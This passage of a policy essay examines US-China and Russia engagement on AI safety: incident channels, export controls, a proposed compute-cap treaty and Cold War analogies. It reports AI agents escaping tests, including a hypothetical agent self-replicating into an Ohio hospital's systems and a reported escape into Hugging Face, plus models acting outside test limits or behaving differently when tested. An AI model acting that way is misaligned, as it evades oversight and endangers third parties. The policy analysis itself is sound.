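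Neither government has published rules on who must approve such a message. In the American company, the head of security would probably take it to the lawyers and then to the chief executive. The lawyers would hesitate, because the message admits that the company's program entered foreign computers without permission. The law itself is less of an obstacle, since American export controls on hacking software exempt information exchanged to respond to an incident. The company could write directly to the supplier in Chengdu, but it would have to go through an American agency to use the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September. If the test had included secret government questions, officials would want to read the message first.

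If a Chinese company's agent had escaped into a hospital in Ohio, the company would have less freedom to share information. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, people in China may not give details of an unpublished software flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Under the Data Security Law, also from 2021, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to foreign police, including the FBI. The security chief could therefore report the flaw to the American company that made the software but not to the hospital, and he could give the FBI server records only with permission. He would also have the counter-espionage law in mind. The safe course would be to report to the regulator and wait for an answer from Beijing.

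Even a few hours' delay matters, because if every copy of the agent makes one more copy each half hour, a single program becomes 4,096 in six hours. Xiao describes the underlying problem as an "expertise-authority gap," in which the people who understand the most advanced models work in companies and universities, while governments have the power to handle a national crisis. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of both countries. Naming contacts would not settle whether the engineer is allowed to call them.

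Hecker's experience suggests a way to shorten the delay. In the 1990s the head of China's weapons academy could approve foreign visits and joint projects himself, and needed permission from above only if foreign officials took part. Yang advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". A warning from one company's engineers to another's might likewise travel faster than one between ministries. But what happened to the exchange after 1999 gives any manager a reason to refuse approval. Hu told Hecker that the Cox report had damaged him and his general personally, which is why they later wanted the word "legal" in writing.

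A company's security chief would want that assurance in writing before an accident. The two governments could agree on a short form with the items in the table, and each could promise its own companies that nobody will be prosecuted for filling it in honestly. Bucknall and colleagues class common definitions of an AI incident, and of what to report to whom, as protocols, the area where they see little danger in cooperating. The blank form gives away no secrets, so only the entries would require sensitive decisions, mostly the one about the flaw.

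Defenders can sometimes use a rival's AI model without asking permission. Xiao refers to an incident in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A Chinese open model from Z.ai reportedly helped to contain it. She uses the case to show why countries must cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. The case supports a narrower point, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American and nobody had to warn Beijing. Z.ai had already published the model, so the defenders could download it and run it on their own computers, as could an attacker.

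## Whether engagement is worth its costs

Test results, unreleased models and emergency plans, unlike published models, are available abroad only if someone in the country that has them agrees to share them. People who think the risk of an AI disaster is serious disagree about what to ask for and what to give up in return.

### One problem at a time

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that Washington and Beijing start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks the concern is "no longer one-sided", as it was when officials met in Geneva in 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests had given results similar to his company's. Singer would have the two sides compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave,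 without sharing specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that each government explain how it tests models and what it does about the results, without negotiating or making its own precautions depend on the other's. They take this idea of "parallel" action from Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan. Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, where, in their view, the two sides negotiated the timing of the announcement but each had its own reasons for the policy. They would leave out chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing its models.

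From the Chinese side, Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* recommends engagement in "narrow, issue-specific areas" because trust is too low for anything larger. She argues that talk of a race puts speed first and makes even precautions look like strategic moves. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she adds two conditions. Governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, and scientists need places to meet, online or in third countries, where taking part will not jeopardize a future visa.

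These proposals are attractive mainly because they ask for little that either government would refuse, but that also limits what they can achieve. Suppose an American company finds that its new model can attack power grids and holds it back for three months. Under parallel action, no Chinese company would have to do the same, so the American company would still fear that a rival will use those three months. With better tests, the company would know more about the danger but would have the same reason to hurry. The talks also need competent staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models and approve the next step, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

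### A limit for everyone

MIRI wants the governments to remove that reason to hurry. In a draft treaty from November 2025, its researchers proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips under monitoring.

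That ceiling is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's order required a report, so compliance is much harder to verify. On the earlier assumptions about chips, a site with 100,000 of them would reach MIRI's limit in about seven hours. A company that hid 5,000 chips in a warehouse would reach it in less than six days, compared with 19 months for Biden's threshold, so inspectors would have to find almost every warehouse. Sixteen chips would take about five years, which helps to explain why the draft starts monitoring at that number.

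MIRI cites Chinese leaders' statements as evidence of "their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Most American officials have not used such strong words. But in the July 2026 speech that MIRI quotes on loss of control, Xi also urged delegates to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A treaty that capped training would stop the developers Xi was encouraging from building models above the cap.

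Trump does not want a treaty either. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist, but their best argument does not depend on it. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, an unlikely agreement that prevents it deserves more effort than a likely one that doesn't. Most officials in both capitals, however, talk as if the main danger is criminals with hacking tools, and someone who believes that has no reason to favor the unlikely agreement.

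### Talks from the front

Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, thinks they depend on America's lead in AI. He told CNBC that the discussions were possible "because we are in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026), and he did not think they would happen if China led (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He wanted to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

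Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, makes the fuller case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. In his view, Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with powerful models, and he cites its conduct in Geneva as evidence. He also notes that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which strong powers protect their advantages. As long as China is only eight months behind and expects to catch up, he argues, it will not accept real limits, and any agreement would be "impossible to verify".

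McGuire proposes a narrow dialogue on safety together with "maximum pressure", in which Washington would close the gaps in its chip controls and extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks this is feasible because, by his figures, China will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. With a lead that large, he argues, Beijing would fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its word because superior American models could detect cheating. He thinks the two alternatives are worse: loosening the controls and hoping for good faith, or waiting for a disaster.

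The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. The Soviet Union accepted the partial test ban in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, but it signed the treaty on missile defence in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. China has for years refused to join American and Russian talks on nuclear limits because its arsenal is much smaller, so being behind has not made it eager to negotiate. And if Chinese strategists see arms control as a tool of stronger powers, a bigger American lead would seem to confirm that view. McGuire also doesn't explain how a better model would let Washington see what a Chinese company is training.

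People also disagree about whether the controls work. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that he supported them in January 2023 because they might give the United States a large lead, but that by 2026 he was arguing they had failed. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. Both could be right, because a country that is years behind in chips can be only months behind in models if its engineers use computing well or rent it abroad. The gap of four to ten months has not closed since the controls began, nor has it grown to the 18 months that McGuire wants.

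### On equal terms

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar who proposed exchanging incident reports, refuses to accept Bessent's "U.S. values". In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) rules out treating one country's test results as an international standard, or using safety checks as a "pretext for intrusive audits of model weights" or of training data. She also fears that Washington could use AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

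Cai has a good deal of evidence for the complaint about reciprocity. The American government has tested DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models and published the results. MacCarthy and Schonander report that when Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown flaws in software, it shared the model with a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. Cai also expects pressure to backfire. She told the news site Guancha, whose interview the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reproduces, that a campaign against Chinese models would produce the effect Washington fears most, because their developers would stop trying to catch up on American terms.

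Her ban on audits would rule out the step in which inspectors confirm that a company has submitted the model it actually trained. The ban might be less limiting than it seems, since most Chinese developers publish their weights, which anyone can examine. American companies, which keep theirs secret, would probably be the first to object to such an inspection. Her condition on open models is more limiting, because the decision to publish is one of the most useful things to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest avoiding this problem by working with China to make open models safer without asking it to stop releasing them.

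### Borrowed respectability

Engagement gives a state-led alliance the foreign recognition it wants. Russia's AI Alliance counts its foreign signatories, and CnAISDA launched in Paris with an English-only website. A foreign professor who signs the Russian Code raises that count but gets no test, inspection or answer in return. If Papyshev and Yarime are right that such codes help companies avoid regulation, the signature also makes the code easier to defend in Russia.

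Engagement can also harm local scientists. When a government licenses one body to speak for a field, it benefits if foreigners talk only to that body. A researcher in Shanghai who doubts the official line then has one fewer person to tell, and the foreigners hear only what the licensed body wants them to hear. They can end up lending their reputations to a false account, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson did after his first inquiry into the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

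One drawback of engagement is that it can lend prestige to state-aligned institutions, though nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI. It is probably modest in China, whose government does not need a foreign institute's approval to be taken seriously on the subject. It also depends on the kind of engagement. Running the same test in London and Shanghai and publishing both sets of results gives CnAISDA some prestige, but requires it to produce results. A joint declaration of principles gives it the same prestige without requiring that work.

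### Chips for promises

Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject a deal in which Washington loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The exchange would be very unequal. If Chinese companies could buy 100,000 advanced chips in return for Beijing's promise that every new model would pass a test for help with making pathogens, the chips would arrive within months and work for years. Washington would have trouble checking the tests, and Beijing could drop them whenever relations worsened. Rented computing would be safer to trade, since the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer who breaks a promise, though the customer would keep any model it had already trained.

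The US Commerce Department has just restricted that option. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. They also need one to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, except for qualifying American buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. In September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid this sort of timing.

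The two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI that day, which fits McGuire's view that chip controls do not prevent cooperation on safety. The missing November exchange is harder to reconcile with his view, though no public information connects it with the chip rule.

Keeping safety talks separate from trade is harder when the same people handle both. During the May summit, which launched the AI talks, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. Bessent told CNBC he knew nothing about the approvals, and there is no evidence that anyone traded them for the talks. But a Chinese negotiator who got chip approvals and talks in the same week might reasonably try for both again. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another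 way to contain China, according to a column in the Jewish World Review that also argued for keeping the talks out of the trade dispute.

### The price of waiting

A few officials who spend two days a month comparing tests do not slow down anyone's engineers. The talks cause delay only if a government holds back something else to protect them. Xiao's request shows how this could happen. Trump and Xi scheduled four meetings between May and December 2026. If Washington had issued no new restrictions in the month before each meeting, the pauses would have covered nearly four months of the year, and Chinese buyers could have used each one to stock up on chips. A promise not to announce anything in the same week as a meeting would cause much less delay.

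Talks can also help the side that worries about falling behind. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told a San Francisco audience that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and what has gone wrong there, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She added that it helps Americans understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a good argument to make for talks in Washington, but making it publicly gives Chinese security officers a reason to keep their best engineers at home.

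The companies' behaviour affects the race more than any meeting does. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Amodei, when he announced a precautionary slowdown in September, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also slowed his company's work that month, wrote that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Their counterparts in Beijing cannot easily tell how much either company has slowed. Scientists who know both the American and Chinese companies could at least ask what work has stopped and what has continued.

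### Russia

None of these writers had Russia in mind, and US sanctions largely determine what engagement with the AI Alliance is possible. Washington has imposed blocking sanctions on the Alliance's three state-controlled founders: the state investment fund RDIF in February 2022, Sberbank in April 2022 and Gazprom Neft in January 2025. While these sanctions stand, an American needs a Treasury licence to provide services to any of the three. The law exempts information that already exists, so a researcher could send Sberbank a published paper on testing models for hacking skills, but adapting the test to Sberbank's GigaChat would probably count as a service. The new chip rule also covers data centres that serve Russian companies, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

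An exception for the alliance would bring little benefit. Sber's engineers work on models about a year behind the American ones, so they are unlikely to encounter a new danger before Alibaba's engineers do. The drawbacks would be much greater than in China, because Russia uses AI in drones that kill people in Ukraine, and a foreign partner would have trouble finding out whether a company's civilian and military projects share staff.

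Nuclear weapons still justify some engagement with Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and both countries have to decide how far AI should help officers judge whether a missile is coming. A warning system that mistakes sunlight on clouds for a launch endangers everyone, even if the country running it has weak chatbots. Retired officers and physicists could discuss how each side checks such warnings without involving Sber, and sanctions on a bank do not prohibit talking to people who are not on a sanctions list. The US National Academy of Sciences made a similar distinction during its 1980 boycott.

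Engagement on biology is more delicate because the State Department has reported since 2021 that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Moscow denies. A model that helps to design pathogens would be most useful to a state that already has the laboratories to make them, so a shared list of dangerous questions to put to models might serve as a guide for weapons work. Outbreak reports and DNA manufacturers' checks on customers' orders are safer subjects.

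Given the treason trials, Russian participants are safer if their government has approved the trip, but approval makes them less candid. Organisers should accept this loss of candour rather than ask a physicist to risk fifteen years in prison.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

McGuire and Xiao both draw on the Cold War. Xiao cites the hotline between Washington and Moscow, while McGuire argues that the Cuban missile crisis taught American and Soviet leaders a fear that China's leaders never learned. His claim that nuclear negotiations produced no substantive result before the crisis is slightly too strong. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed, banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let each party inspect the others' stations. But the hotline and the partial test ban followed within ten months of the crisis.

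AI has had smaller scares. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts how models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests in the summer of 2026. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel without waiting for a catastrophe. The idea for the channel was older than those incidents, so they may only have made it more urgent.

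Soviet physicists could advise their government about nuclear tests but could not cancel one. Managers at Moonshot need no treaty to delay a release or to let British testers examine a model first, as the company did with Kimi K3. Talks between scientists are therefore more useful than they were in the 1960s, provided that company staff attend. Otherwise, professors from both countries can agree on a limit without anyone who trains models having heard the argument for it.

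Unlike hydrogen bombs, Chinese AI models are widely available to the public. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that they grew from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later, and that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Conversations about evidence are more useful as a result, because a scientist in London can check a Chinese colleague's claim about a published model on her own computers, while Meselson had no such way to check the autopsy photographs in 1988. But agreements to hold back are harder to get, because AI companies that hold back could lose customers, which was not a risk for Soviet weapons laboratories when they stopped testing.

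The American case against missile defence took eight years to go from a conference in India to a treaty. McGuire estimates that AI capability doubles every four months. At that rate, models became 128 times more capable in the 28 months between the official sessions in Geneva and New York, though capability has no precise unit. When AI changes that fast, slow persuasion at annual meetings is less useful, but existing relationships are more useful because nobody has time to build trust after an AI agent escapes.

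Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3 now that its weights are public, whereas governments can dismantle missiles. Scientists therefore have to reach developers before a release, since talks even a week later would achieve very little. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about twenty H200 chips just to hold it in memory. Few criminals own such equipment, and most would have to rent it. Cloud companies in both countries can therefore provide a partial remedy by watching for misuse by their customers, and they could usefully share their methods. This remedy will become less effective as smaller models that run on cheap machines gradually improve.

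No instrument comparable to the seismometers in Kazakhstan exists for measuring dangerous abilities in AI. Testers can only record how a model responds to their prompts, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Until that changes, a foreign colleague's assurance about an unreleased model has to be taken on trust, so it is weaker evidence than the seismic recordings were.

The missing instrument also makes comparing test results the most useful joint task for scientists. Even seismologists, who had used their instruments for decades, disagreed along national lines over the records in 1959. Researchers in Shanghai and London, who already share testing software, could test the same Chinese models now, compare their results and work out the reasons for any differences.
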